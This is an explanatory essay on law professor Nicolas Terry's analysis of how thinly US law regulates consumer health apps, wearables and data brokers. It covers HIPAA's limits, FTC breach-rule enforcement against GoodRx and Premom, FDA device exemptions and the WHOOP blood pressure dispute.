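# Nicolas Terry on the thin regulation of consumer-facing health technologies

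## What Terry studies and how he measures regulation

Health apps, fitness trackers, wellness websites and home genetic tests collect much of the same information as a doctor's office, but in the United States their users have far less legal protection than patients do. Nicolas Terry, a professor at Indiana University's Robert H. McKinney School of Law, has made this gap one of his main subjects. He was born in England, studied at Kingston and Cambridge, and taught at Exeter and Saint Louis University before moving to Indiana in January 2012, according to the IU McKinney School of Law's *Hall Center Welcomes Health Law Expert Nicolas Terry to the Faculty* (2012). Most of his research concerns the overlap of medicine, law and information technology.

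He set out his view most fully in *Assessing the Thin Regulation of Consumer-Facing Health Technologies* (2020), a nine-page article in a *Journal of Law, Medicine and Ethics* symposium issue on health research outside federal oversight. Slides from the project behind the issue, *Unregulated Health Research Using Mobile Devices* by Rothstein, Wilbanks and colleagues, explain why some research isn't covered. The federal rules that protect human research subjects bind people and institutions that take federal money. Separate rules bind those who plan to seek approval for a product from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices. A patient group or self-experimenter running a study from a phone may fall under neither. Phones also make recruitment quick. mPower, an app-based study of Parkinson's disease, enrolled 14,684 people in its first six months.

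Most of the symposium's 21 articles deal with research and the people who do it. Terry wrote about the apps and devices those people use. He also considered businesses that use the same products to gather health data to sell advertising, and he put the word "research" in scare quotes when applying it to that data gathering.

### Which technologies count

Terry writes that it is not enough to point to an unregulated space and call it a problem. He limits his study to consumer-facing technologies that rely on data the consumer generates or gathers. These technologies include phones and their apps, web apps, social media platforms, and diagnostic or genetic tests that companies sell directly to the public. The data include readings from wearables and medical records that patients have downloaded.

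Terry and Gunter (2018), in *Regulating Mobile Mental Health Apps*, had already distinguished provider-facing from consumer-facing technology. Hospitals and doctors control the provider-facing kind. Their example is a Veterans Administration program that scans six million patient records to find the veterans at highest risk of suicide. Developers market the consumer-facing kind directly to people who have decided for themselves that they need it. The content of the two kinds can be nearly the same. Terry and Gunter note that many depression apps are little more than electronic versions of the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire that clinicians also use.

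The legal setting differs a great deal, mainly because of HIPAA, the 1996 health insurance statute. Its privacy, security and breach rules apply to "covered entities", meaning most traditional health care providers, health plans and the clearinghouses that process their claims. The rules also apply to these entities' contractors, known as business associates. App developers are seldom covered entities or business associates. Terry uses the term "HIPAA-free zone" for the places where health data circulate without this protection.

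A single medical record can be inside and outside the zone at once because data are non-rival, meaning that copying them leaves the original in place. Terry described the consequences to a House subcommittee in July 2016, in testimony that the House Committee on Energy and Commerce published in *The Disrupter Series* (2017). Suppose a patient uses an app to fetch her record from the hospital. HIPAA protects the hospital's copy, but if she bought the app from an app store, it very probably does not protect the identical copy on her phone. If she then adds readings from a fitness tracker and sends the result to her doctor, the enlarged record also exists in two copies under different rules. Terry said he could not explain this to a patient.

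The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which administers HIPAA, took the same position in April 2019 in an official answer to providers, *Does a HIPAA covered entity that fulfills an individual's request to transmit*. Whether HIPAA protects a blood test result on a patient's phone depends on the relationship between the app and the provider. If the provider supplied the app, or someone supplied it on the provider's behalf, HIPAA still applies and the provider may be liable for what the app discloses. If the patient chose an independent app, HIPAA protection ends when the app receives the record, and the provider has no HIPAA responsibility even if the app later suffers a breach.

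The two kinds of technology sometimes overlap. Another witness at the 2016 hearing, Bettina Experton, ran a company whose app let Medicare patients carry their claims history and show it to the next doctor they saw. Terry accepted at the hearing that regulators might need hybrid categories for such products.

### Depth and reach

Terry compares bodies of regulation by placing them on a chart with two axes. The vertical axis shows depth, or how strict the rules are, and the horizontal axis shows reach, or how many products, businesses or activities they cover. He draws one chart for data protection and another for product safety because US law treats the two separately.

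On the data side, HIPAA has a neighbor in the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair or deceptive business practices across most of the economy. On the safety side, the FDA subjects drugs and medical devices to some form of scrutiny before they go on sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees ordinary consumer goods and mostly acts after a product has proved dangerous, by recalling or banning it. Terry's foreign comparison is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to all industries and limits what a business may collect in the first place. His descriptions put the five roughly here:

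| Regime | Reach (horizontal axis) | Depth (vertical axis) |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Narrow: providers, insurers, clearinghouses and their contractors | Middling: real duties once a provider holds the data, few limits on collecting it |
| FTC | Wide: most businesses, inside and outside health care | Shallow: mainly action against misleading claims and broken privacy promises |
| FDA | Limited to the medical domain, where it covers software as well as hardware | Deep, most of all for drugs; less so for devices |
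| CPSC | Wide: most consumer products | Shallow: mostly recalls and bans after the fact |
| GDPR | Wide: any industry that processes personal data | Deep: limits on collection as well as on later use |

In these terms, "thin" regulation can be shallow, narrow or both. The FTC's authority is broad but shallow, while HIPAA is much stricter but narrow. When someone downloads a period-tracking app from an app store, the strict rules do not cover the developer, and the rules that do cover it require little. Safety regulation is similar, and Terry compares the CPSC's role there to the FTC's role in data protection. He treats the shallowness of US rules as the clearest sign of under-regulation. He also finds that regulation is fragmented on the horizontal axis, which leaves consumers unsure which regulator, if any, is responsible for a product.

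Terry uses the model as a qualitative aid, without assigning scores, and where a regime sits depends partly on what it is compared with. In 2016, for example, he told Congress that HIPAA was the most stringent privacy protection in the country. In 2020 he described it as somewhat limited in depth, because its rules govern what happens to patient data after collection, while the GDPR's apply earlier. Both descriptions are fair, since the first compares HIPAA with other US protections and the second compares it with the GDPR.

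Enforcement is harder to fit into the chart, which shows how strict rules are and how far they reach, but not the regulator's budget. Terry told the subcommittee that the FTC had a major resource problem. A regime could sit high on the chart and still do little for consumers if the regulator lacked the staff to apply it.

### Why data law is easier to evade

The reach of regulation depends on what Terry calls a regulatory touchstone, the feature that triggers a set of rules. HIPAA's touchstone is the type of custodian holding the data. The FDA's is the type of product, such as a drug or a "device", the statutory term for the medical hardware and software the agency regulates. Terry thinks this difference makes data protection law more open to regulatory arbitrage, which means deliberately doing in a lightly regulated domain what a stricter domain forbids.

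If the rules apply to hospitals and insurers, a company that is neither can collect much the same information without owing any of the same duties. Terry's main example is the data broker, a business that collects and sells data about people it has no direct relationship with. At the House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing, he described a shopper who uses a supermarket loyalty card to buy a diabetes testing kit. Data about the purchase goes to brokers, who add social media activity and data from mobile devices until they have what he called a surrogate version of a person's health life, without using any medical records.

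A device maker cannot avoid regulation as easily. The statutory definition of a device covers both software and hardware, and it applies regardless of who sells the product or whether it is sold through doctors or directly to the public.

Terry says only that product regulation is *less* open to arbitrage, and he is right to treat the difference as one of degree. In 2016 Congress took software out of the device category if its purpose is to promote healthy habits and has nothing to do with disease. Because this exclusion depends on intended purpose, a developer has some room to choose a product's legal category through how it describes the product. The audience also matters more in practice than the definition suggests. Terry and Gunter observed that the FDA had shown more interest in provider-facing apps than in consumer-facing ones, which often pass as self-help, education or recreation.

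The GDPR, by contrast, applies to personal data, so a company is not exempt simply because it is not a hospital. Terry also wonders whether data protection and safety should remain separate systems, because poor security in a medical device endangers both privacy and health. He thinks the question is especially pressing for products that rely heavily on artificial intelligence, where data and device merge.

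### The 2016 testimony

Terry had made much of this argument on July 13, 2016, before the House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade. The chairman, Michael Burgess, a Texas Republican and a physician, opened the hearing by warning that if the industry failed to deal with privacy and security, Congress would have to, and that its action would probably hold the market back. Terry called "regulation versus innovation" a poor way to frame the issue. He said health apps were both over-regulated and under-regulated, and he organized his case around safety, effectiveness and data protection.

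Terry argued that safety rules fell on the wrong developers. The FDA had signaled that it would regulate most apps lightly but kept its traditional device rules for those that diagnose patients or recommend treatment. He said this deterred responsible developers, while the agency lacked the capacity to pursue the many small sellers whose apps seemed to do these things anyway. Diane Johnson of Johnson & Johnson gave him some support, as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce transcript shows. She said her company could cope with FDA "enforcement discretion", an announced choice not to apply rules that the agency could apply, but firms of two or three people, and their investors, were much less comfortable relying on it. Johnson was not a neutral witness, since her company had helped draft a bill that would write the exemptions into law, but large firms do not usually argue on behalf of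 their smallest competitors.

Terry wanted finer categories. He would strictly regulate an app that might wrongly tell someone that a melanoma was harmless, but he would welcome a watch that could warn him of a heart attack and signal his car to pull over. He thought apps proven harmless should leave the FDA's jurisdiction and become ordinary consumer electronics. This is in slight tension with the 2020 article, in which he counts the removal of low-risk products from FDA oversight as a loss of protection. The two positions are compatible if the agency and Congress released more than the harmless products. By 2020 he was also stressing that people increasingly treat wellness devices as substitutes for parts of clinical care.

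His second issue was effectiveness, because some apps are safe but do not work. Buyers have few ways to tell good apps from bad ones, and Terry doubted that the market would separate them. He backed the FTC's practice of demanding competent and reliable scientific evidence from sellers who claimed their apps could detect melanoma or improve eyesight. Laura Ferris, a dermatologist at the University of Pittsburgh, said she had tested four skin cancer apps, three of them automated and aimed at patients, and none gave an error rate.

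Data protection was the one area where Terry saw no over-regulation. He called the under-regulation "acute" and asked for a federal law to protect health information wherever it is. As a stopgap, he suggested that any agency with the power to push medical records out to patients' apps should also have the power to protect them there. He argued that the federal law would also help innovation, calling it "a necessary precondition for the full embrace" of these apps by doctors and consumers. That claim is weaker than the rest of his case, because a survey that Terry and Gunter cite found that more than half of mobile phone users had already downloaded a health app by 2015, without any such law. Doctors may have had more reason to hold back. At the hearing, Terry doubted that any sane physician would recommend an app without knowing it thoroughly, given the risk of liability.

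## Why health data held by apps has little protection

Most of the under-regulation that Terry described to Congress comes from two limits in HIPAA. Its privacy rule does not cover most companies that make apps and wearables. The rule also restricts what providers and insurers may disclose but leaves them largely free to decide what to collect. Terry mentions one American law that does limit collection, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, but treats it as an exception.

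### Rules built for doctors and patients

In *Chasing Technology for 25 Years*, a 2021 essay in The Regulatory Review for HIPAA's 25th anniversary, Terry traced both limits to the common law duty to keep health care data confidential, which predates HIPAA. In his account, this duty became prominent in the mid-20th century because doctors and public health officials needed information from people, and confidentiality made people more willing to talk. The duty begins only once the patient has shared the information, and it assumes a relationship like the one between doctor and patient. HIPAA kept both features, which is why Terry considers the name "privacy rule" a mistake. He also thinks the public health motive explains why the rule's exceptions so often override its protections.

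HHS wrote the HIPAA privacy rule for a time when health records were kept on paper and sent by fax. HIPAA pushed insurers and providers to send their billing transactions electronically, and the rule protected this newly portable information. In 2009 Congress passed the HITECH Act, which created large subsidies for electronic records, limited the sale of health information, required notice of breaches and strengthened enforcement. Meanwhile, phones, wearables and household devices were starting to produce health data that HIPAA did not cover.

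Terry tempers this criticism by calling HIPAA "a positive outlier in U.S. data protection", because consumer data in other domains lack any comparable safeguard. App users therefore get roughly the same protection as American consumers everywhere else, while patients get more. He also doubts that HIPAA could serve as a model for other industries, since its structure follows the peculiarities of American health care.

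In *Thinking About Healthcare Privacy in 2026*, the WilmerHale privacy lawyer Kirk Nahra (2026) explains that HIPAA protects nearly everything a provider holds about a patient, including a phone number or an email address. Terry asked Congress to protect health information wherever it is held, but Nahra thinks that category is becoming too vague to regulate separately, since even a person's zip code, location or housing can be informative about health. This is a serious objection to a law written only for health data, but a much weaker one to the GDPR, which covers personal data of every kind.

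### One fertility record in three places

If a woman tells a fertility clinic about her cycles and a past miscarriage, HIPAA restricts what the clinic may disclose and requires it to secure the record and notify her of a breach. Her doctor also owes her a duty of confidentiality that does not depend on HIPAA. Even these protections have gaps. In 2024 HHS issued a rule to restrict the use of HIPAA records in investigations of lawful reproductive care, but a federal court in Texas found it unlawful. The court ruled that HHS had improperly limited state public health laws and exceeded its authority (opinion reproduced on FindLaw).

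She then downloads the record to a period-tracking app she chose and adds new dates each month. HIPAA does not apply to the app's copy. Her main protections are now the app's privacy policy, the FTC's power to act if that policy is misleading, and a federal rule on breaches of personal health records. In 2020 Terry reported that the leading fertility and period apps sold deidentified, aggregated data to researchers, marketers, employers, and health insurers. He contrasted them with Euki, a nonprofit's app that keeps everything on the user's phone, where neither the developer nor the phone's maker can see it. Federal law did not require the other developers to do the same.

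A data broker might get information about her from the app or infer a pregnancy from her shopping. She has no relationship with the broker and probably does not know its name. It has made her no promise that the FTC could accuse it of breaking. The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to brokers that also act as consumer reporting agencies, for instance by supplying reports used in credit or hiring decisions. For other brokers, Terry found no meaningful federal response, despite a series of government reports on the problem.

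### How brokers exploit the gap

Terry (2016) separates two effects of this uneven coverage in the book chapter *Big Data and Regulatory Arbitrage in Health Care*. The first, "regulatory disruption," is the trouble that patients, providers and policymakers have when protection is weak and nobody can be sure when it applies. The woman in the example experiences disruption if she cannot tell which copy of her record the law protects. The second is regulatory arbitrage, which Terry says data brokers have practiced successfully.

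In a 2021 essay for The Regulatory Review, Terry describes how data brokers assembled facsimiles of patients' records because the HIPAA privacy rule kept them from getting the records directly. They used data originally covered by HIPAA that had passed through public health agencies (a process he calls laundering), data that patients had gathered themselves, and "medically inflected" data, meaning ordinary information that can indicate a person's health. Some brokers turn the results into scores for financial, physical and mental health, which they sell to life insurers, employers and landlords.

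A broker's facsimile of a medical record can be wrong in ways that the record itself is not, since much of it is inferred. HIPAA gives patients a right to see their records at a clinic, but no such right against a broker. Someone who loses an apartment because of a mistaken health score may never learn that the score exists. This gap in protection is the same whether or not brokers set out to evade HIPAA. It is hard to establish that all of them did, and some would presumably have combined shopping data for marketing anyway.

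### What the FTC can do

The FTC's main power comes from a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The ban applies to app developers that HIPAA does not bind.

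Terry nevertheless calls these powers "thin". In his view, they mostly confine the agency to examining privacy policies and other statements by sellers, with an occasional action against a repeat offender. This gives companies an incentive to promise less privacy. The agency can more easily act against a company that sells fertility data after promising to keep it private than against one that reserves the right to sell it deep in a long privacy policy.

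Procedural limits also weaken the FTC. Tatum (2026) explains in *Ring the Alarm* that the agency must go through a complex process to write general rules against unfair or deceptive practices, unless Congress has authorized a simpler process for a particular subject. The FTC also generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the ban on such practices.

After reviewing proposals for new legislation, Terry concluded in a 2016 chapter that the FTC's powers "remain the primary defenses against big data abuses". This is compatible with calling those powers thin, because he was only ranking the available defenses, and these were weak when Congress was inactive and HIPAA did not apply.

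Jennifer Wagner wrote *The Federal Trade Commission and Consumer Protections for Mobile Health Apps* (2020) for the same symposium as Terry. She sees "an important role" for the FTC in overseeing health apps and offers modest recommendations for strengthening it. Several of the cases she cites concern false claims about what an app could do for acne, melanoma or eyesight, and so had little to do with data.

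Wagner also cites a more generous reading of the FTC's privacy powers in her notes. The legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog saw the agency moving from "broken promises" toward "broken expectations", which would let it act when a company exploits users' mistaken beliefs, even if its policy is accurate. That would give the FTC's powers more depth than Terry allows. But Wagner also cites Keegan and Schroeder, who found that the FTC had used unfairness in privacy cases as "an intensifier" of deception claims. On that evidence, Terry's description was fair for 2020.

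### The breach rule and its first cases

Congress had already given the FTC a stronger tool in the 2009 Recovery Act, which contained HITECH and told the agency to write a breach rule for companies that keep "personal health records" outside HIPAA. Under the FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule*, such a company must notify affected people within 60 days of discovering a breach. It must also notify the FTC and, if the breach affects at least 500 residents of a state, the news media. Violations carry civil penalties. Terry cited this rule in 2021 as proof that Congress could protect health data outside traditional care. Enforcement had formally begun in February 2010, but the FTC had not brought any cases when he wrote.

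In September 2021 the Federal Trade Commission issued a policy statement that its Health Breach Notification Rule covered most health apps. It added that a company that shared users' health data without their authorization had committed a breach, even if no hacker was involved.

The first case came in February 2023, against GoodRx, which offers drug discounts and telehealth visits. The FTC alleged that the company had sent details of users' prescriptions and conditions to Facebook, Google and others, despite promising since at least 2017 never to share personal health information with advertisers. In August 2019, for example, GoodRx compiled lists of people who had bought particular medicines, including drugs for heart disease and blood pressure. It uploaded their email addresses, phone numbers and advertising IDs to Facebook and then showed them health-related ads. It also displayed a seal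 that falsely suggested it complied with HIPAA.

GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million, or less than three cents for each of the more than 55 million people who had visited or used its site and apps since January 2017. The FTC did not allege that GoodRx had shared data on all of them. The company said the settlement's requirements would have "no material impact" on its business, according to MobiHealthNews' *GoodRx shared health data with Google and Facebook, FTC says*. A consumer watchdog had first exposed the sharing three years before the FTC's case.

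In May 2023 the FTC brought its second case, against Easy Healthcare, whose ovulation tracker, Premom, had hundreds of thousands of users. The company had built the app with software development kits, ready-made code from other companies, and some of these kits sent users' activity back to their suppliers. The FTC alleged that Google and the marketing firm AppsFlyer received data about users' fertility and pregnancies through the kits. Two analytics firms based in China received precise locations and device identifiers that users could not reset. Easy Healthcare had called the information Premom collected "nonidentifiable", but the FTC's business blog explained that third parties could trace it to real people.

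Easy Healthcare paid a $100,000 federal penalty, which the Department of Justice said reflected the company's ability to pay. It paid another $100,000 to Connecticut, Oregon and the District of Columbia. The company told users that the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing, according to CBS News' *Settlement reached after fertility app Premom shared user health data*.

The court orders were much tougher than the fines. Both companies accepted a permanent ban on sharing health data for advertising, and both must get users' consent before sharing it for other purposes. They also had to seek deletion of the data they had already shared. Premom may keep personal information only as long as the purpose of collecting it requires, which resembles a GDPR principle. These terms are strict, but they bind only two companies. In both cases the government also relied heavily on broken promises,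 as Terry's account would predict, although it alleged unfairness as well.

Tatum argues that GoodRx's customers could not have sued the company themselves, because *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision, requires more harm than a violated privacy policy. This may overstate the obstacle, since the Court allowed claims by people whose misleading credit files had reached third parties, and GoodRx's data had reached third parties too. Still, users can hardly sue over sharing they never hear about, so a notification rule has some value.

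### What the 2024 amendment changed

The FTC voted three to two in April 2024 to write its 2021 position into its Health Breach Notification Rule (Inside Privacy, *FTC Issues Final Rule to Expand Scope*, 2024). The amended rule (FTC, *Health Breach Notification Rule*, 2024) took effect on July 29.

Its coverage of apps depends on a chain of definitions. A tool for tracking fertility, sleep or diet counts as a health care service, so its developer counts as a health care provider, and the dates a user types in count as health information that a provider has received. The app is a personal health record if it has the technical capacity to draw information from more than one source. The second source need not contain health information. The 2021 statement gave the example of a blood sugar app that takes readings from the user and dates from the phone's calendar.

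Commissioners Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson thought this chain was circular. Their dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, Joined by Commissioner Andrew Ferguson* (2024), pointed out that the statute lists hospitals, physicians and similar providers before "any other person furnishing health care services or supplies". They argued that, under the usual rules of interpretation, the last phrase should cover only providers like those listed. The majority replied that this reading made the phrase redundant.

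The dissenters also challenged the majority's assurance that the rule covers only apps "more than tangentially relating to health". They asked whether a gas station's loyalty app would qualify if the station sold Advil, and whether adding pregnancy tests would change the answer. Their argument is stronger here, because the limit appears in the FTC's explanation and not in the rule itself. This objection doesn't weaken the policy case for covering a period tracker, but it is harder to say whether Congress covered one in 2009, when few such apps existed.

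In Terry's terms, the amendment mainly added reach, or at least made official the reach that the FTC had asserted since 2021. It also added some depth by expressly counting unauthorized sharing as a breach, so a developer that sends health data to an advertiser without permission must now tell its users or risk a penalty. The FTC has said since 2009 that disclosures buried in a long privacy policy do not give users a meaningful choice. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *FTC Finalizes Expansion of Health Breach Notification Rule's Broad Applicability* (2024), therefore saw the breach rule turning into a privacy restriction on virtually all health and wellness apps.

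A developer can still collect as much data as it likes and share whatever users agree to share. The amendment also does little about a broker that infers a pregnancy from shopping data and keeps no record on the woman's behalf. The value of notice is also questionable. Nahra, writing about state breach laws, points out that people can act on the theft of a Social Security number but can do almost nothing after a hacker steals the details of their ankle surgery. His point is weaker for unauthorized sharing, since a user who learns that an app has been sending her data to Facebook can at least delete the app.

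The amendment has since lost its political support. By 2026, the FTC's website listed Khan, Slaughter and Bedoya, who had backed it in a joint statement, as former commissioners, and Ferguson, who had dissented with Holyoak, as chairman. Tatum argues that the amendment is within the FTC's authority but warns that courts have become less willing to accept agencies' interpretations of their own powers.

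Ferguson's position would still allow enforcement against health apps. He and Holyoak supported vigorous enforcement of the privacy laws Congress had given the FTC, and they agreed that the original 2009 rule covered GoodRx, which received prescription data from pharmacies and pharmacy benefit managers. Under their reading, the rule would be much harder to apply to a period tracker that holds only what its user types in.

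## Why most health apps and wearables escape safety review

The FDA can review a health app before sale only if the app is a device, which federal law defines as an article intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. Congress created a system in 1976 that divides devices into three classes. Class I devices must meet general rules, class II devices must also meet special controls for their type of product, and class III devices need the agency's approval before sale. In *Of Regulating Healthcare AI and Robots* (2019), Terry pointed out that this system covers everything from tongue depressors to surgical robots. Most health apps and fitness trackers still reach buyers without FDA review because the agency and Congress have released them from it in stages.

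### How the device category shrank

The FDA acted first, using guidance documents from 2013 onward to announce enforcement discretion over apps it considered low risk, such as those that coach or prompt their users. It still urged, but did not require, the makers of any app that might be a device to follow its manufacturing quality rules.

Congress went further in 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act removed healthy-lifestyle software from the legal definition of a medical device. Terry observed that the FDA had already chosen not to enforce its device rules for most of this software, including fitness trackers. The Act therefore changed little at first, but it made the exemption harder to reverse, since that now requires new legislation rather than the withdrawal of FDA guidance. The Act also excluded some software that advises doctors, provided they can independently review the basis for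 its advice. IBM reportedly lobbied for exclusions of this kind to protect its Watson health software.

Terry suggests two possible motives for this retreat without choosing between them. Officials and legislators may have thought that most consumer products carried very little risk, or they may have feared that heavy regulation was stifling innovation.

Terry predicted that the FDA's Software Precertification Program (Pre-Cert), which the agency began testing in 2017, would probably remove still more consumer-facing devices from direct scrutiny. The FDA would appraise a manufacturer's "culture of quality" and use that appraisal to shorten its review of the company's products. It would also monitor how the products performed after sale. Apple, Fitbit and Samsung were among the nine companies in the pilot.

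The FDA ended its software precertification pilot in September 2022. *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the agency's report, concluded that the approach was "not practical to implement" under existing law. The FDA had limited the pilot to nine companies because federal paperwork law requires White House approval before an agency collects the same information from ten or more. It had also tested only one route to market, the one for new types of device, which left few products to study. Any special controls it wrote for a participant's device would also have applied to competitors' similar devices. The agency could not make participants provide information that the law did not already require.

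Every product submitted to the FDA during the Pre-Cert pilot still went through ordinary review. Staff prepared "mock" Pre-Cert packages alongside the real applications and compared the two. Terry's forecast about Pre-Cert was therefore wrong, although he had mentioned doubts about its legal basis and cited a 2018 letter from Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith. One expert who had given the agency the same warning told RAPS, in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*, that he felt vindicated. The FDA's report still calls for new legislation to support something similar. But Terry was right about the general direction. In 2026 the agency relaxed its rules for wearables through guidance, the method it had used in 2013.

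### What protects the users of exempt products

Once a product escapes FDA review, its users depend mainly on remedies that apply after something has gone wrong. The CPSC can order or negotiate a recall. *Liability for Mobile Health and Wearable Technologies* (Terry and Wiley, 2016) gives the example of the Fitbit Force, a wristband the company recalled in 2014 after more than 10,000 buyers complained of blisters and rashes. Fitbit avoided recalling another model, the Flex, by agreeing to warn buyers about nickel and other allergens. This oversight suits injuries that people can see and report, but it is much less likely to catch a comfortable wristband that gives the wrong heart rate.

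An injured user can also sue under state product liability law, which covers defects in manufacture, design or warnings. Terry and Wiley thought that courts could apply existing doctrines to health apps, but they found few decided cases. An app may not even count as a "product" under this law. An influential summary of American tort law defines products as tangible property, which fits a wristband better than software. The few courts to consider the issue seemed willing to hold software makers liable, by analogy with earlier cases about defective aeronautical charts.

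On paper, a company selling an unreviewed wellness band has less protection from product liability lawsuits than one selling an FDA-approved heart implant. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law generally blocks state product liability claims over class III devices that the FDA has approved. Claims usually survive if the agency instead cleared the device because it resembled an existing one. Terry noted in 2019 that the maker of a product that is not a device cannot use the *Riegel* defense at all.

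Suing is difficult in practice. The family of a cyclist who died chasing a record sued Strava, whose app gives the fastest riders the title "King of the Mountain", but a California court ruled in 2013 that he had accepted the risks of cycling. Strict product liability does not cover a product that merely disappoints, so buyers who alleged that Fitbit devices overestimated their sleep by 67 minutes a night had to rely on warranty, fraud and consumer protection law. If a misleading reading delayed someone's treatment, the harm would be physical, but the patient would still have to prove that the reading caused the delay and that the delay caused the illness.

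Terry and Wiley expected litigation to become a significant form of regulation while the agencies held back. They did not think developers would welcome this, because nobody can be sure how courts will treat a new technology. Light regulation can therefore leave a careful company with more uncertainty than a clear rule would.

Terry and Gunter say the FDA has essentially ceded the question of whether an app works to the FTC. In 2015 the FTC acted against the sellers of two apps, MelApp and Mole Detective. Users photographed a mole and entered some other information, and the sellers claimed the apps could then calculate the risk that it was cancerous. The FTC demanded that sellers support such claims with blinded human clinical tests that matched how people would really use the app and included a representative range of skin lesions. Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented because she thought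 this standard too high for a relatively safe product. A federal appeals court nevertheless upheld the FTC's general approach to health claims in *POM Wonderful v. FTC*, a case about pomegranate juice.

A false all-clear could persuade someone with melanoma not to see a doctor, so Ohlhausen had a point only if "safe" means that the app itself cannot injure anyone. The FTC's standard was demanding, close to what a medical regulator might ask for, but the agency applied it only after the apps were on sale and only because the sellers had made claims it could challenge. Software that estimates cancer risk also appears to meet the definition of a device, so the FDA could have stopped these products earlier.

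Terry also criticizes how the FDA evaluates the devices it does review. The agency asks whether a device is reasonably safe and effective for a particular use, but not whether it works better than other devices or treatments or is worth the money. He thinks this omission matters more now that wearables are replacing some clinical care. In 2019 he contrasted the American system with the British and German bodies that assess new health technologies, partly to decide what a national health system should cover or pay.

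A buyer choosing between a wristband and an ordinary arm cuff would want this comparison. But requiring every developer to run comparative trials would be expensive and would hurt small firms most. Independent testing may provide some of the same information at lower cost. Terry and Wiley cite a study that checked 30 popular exercise apps against the guidelines of the American College of Sports Medicine, in which only one app scored above 50 percent.

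### Blood pressure on the wrist

The limits of the wellness exemption became a public dispute in 2025. WHOOP, which makes fitness bands, had added a feature called Blood Pressure Insights that gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. In late June, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a House committee that he wanted all Americans to use wearables (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, *Blood Pressure Rising*, 2025). On July 14 the FDA, which is part of his department, warned WHOOP that it was selling an unauthorized medical device.

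WHOOP had argued that it did not intend its blood pressure feature for diagnosis and that the Cures Act exclusion for healthy-lifestyle software covered it. The FDA rejected both arguments in its warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025). It reasoned that a blood pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the seller calls it. It also cited the green, yellow and orange gauge that displayed the user's reading, and WHOOP's promise of "medical-grade" insights. WHOOP's disclaimers did not change the agency's view, because the agency had evidence that people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension.

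The FDA added that estimating blood pressure is not a low-risk function. If the band gave someone with hypertension a falsely low reading, they might feel reassured and put off treatment. A doctor who then found high blood pressure might dismiss it as nervousness about being in a clinic. Untreated hypertension, which often has no symptoms, can lead to strokes, heart attacks and kidney failure. Bloomberg Law reported in *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) that WHOOP refused to turn the feature off.

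On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on general wellness products. It now accepts that a noninvasive wearable may estimate blood pressure, blood glucose, oxygen saturation or heart rate variability without meeting the rules for devices. The estimates must be for wellness use only and must not create a safety risk or replace a device that the FDA has authorized, according to Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026). One permitted example is a product that shows blood pressure beside sleep and pulse data without mentioning any disease. Another is a wearable that estimates how food affects blood glucose, if its maker specifically warns people with diabetes not to use it (Covington, *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products*, 2026).

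The FDA closed the WHOOP case on June 17, 2026. Its two-paragraph letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026), cited the new guidance and changes WHOOP had made to the feature and its labeling, but did not list those changes. The agency said it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the modified version. It did not decide that the feature was no longer a device, so WHOOP benefits from enforcement discretion rather than a statutory exclusion.

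The new guidance is hard to reconcile with the warning letter. In 2025 the FDA's main safety concern was that users would trust inaccurate readings, and it had evidence that disclaimers did not prevent this. Yet in 2026 it relied partly on conditions about how companies present their products. WHOOP may have made its feature safer, but a wellness label does not make a sensor more accurate. The case also weakens Terry's claim that product regulation is harder to evade than data protection law, since two wristbands with the same sensor can now face very different rules depending on their stated purpose.

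There is nevertheless a good case for regulating such products lightly. The FDA noted in the warning letter that doctors' guidelines encourage people to check their blood pressure at home. Since hypertension often goes unnoticed, even a rough estimate could prompt someone to buy a proper cuff or see a doctor. The agency had also argued in its Pre-Cert report that its device rules, built around fixed classes, fit poorly with software that developers update frequently. A company that must wait for a new review may be slower to correct a fault. But these benefits depend on how often the estimates mislead people, which a review before sale would examine.

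This case overlaps with Terry's worry that device rules deter responsible developers of diagnostic apps. In 2019 he also cited the legal scholar Nicholson Price's view that the FDA's piecemeal approach produced both too much regulation and too little. But Terry wanted strict rules for apps whose mistakes could be dangerous. A falsely low blood pressure reading can delay treatment, just as a false all-clear for melanoma can.

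The 2026 policy also doesn't solve the problem Terry originally raised. Hardian Health's *Blood pressure, wearables, and FDA General Wellness Guidance* explains that on January 23 the FDA issued draft guidance on the clinical testing it expects for cuffless blood pressure monitors that count as medical devices. A company that wants to help users detect hypertension must therefore plan for clinical tests and FDA review, while one that avoids mentioning hypertension may be able to skip both. This gives developers a reason to make vaguer claims instead of producing the better evidence Terry wanted.

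### Chatbots and the line between data and safety

Terry asked in 2020 whether data protection and product safety could remain separate systems as AI merged data with devices. Health chatbots are a good test of this question. In 2019 he described them as triage programs that compared a user's symptoms with large databases and suggested an over-the-counter remedy or a visit to a doctor. Terry and Gunter had already discussed Woebot, a chatbot that used ideas from cognitive behavioral therapy to help people monitor their moods. Some chatbots released in 2026 can also use a person's medical records.

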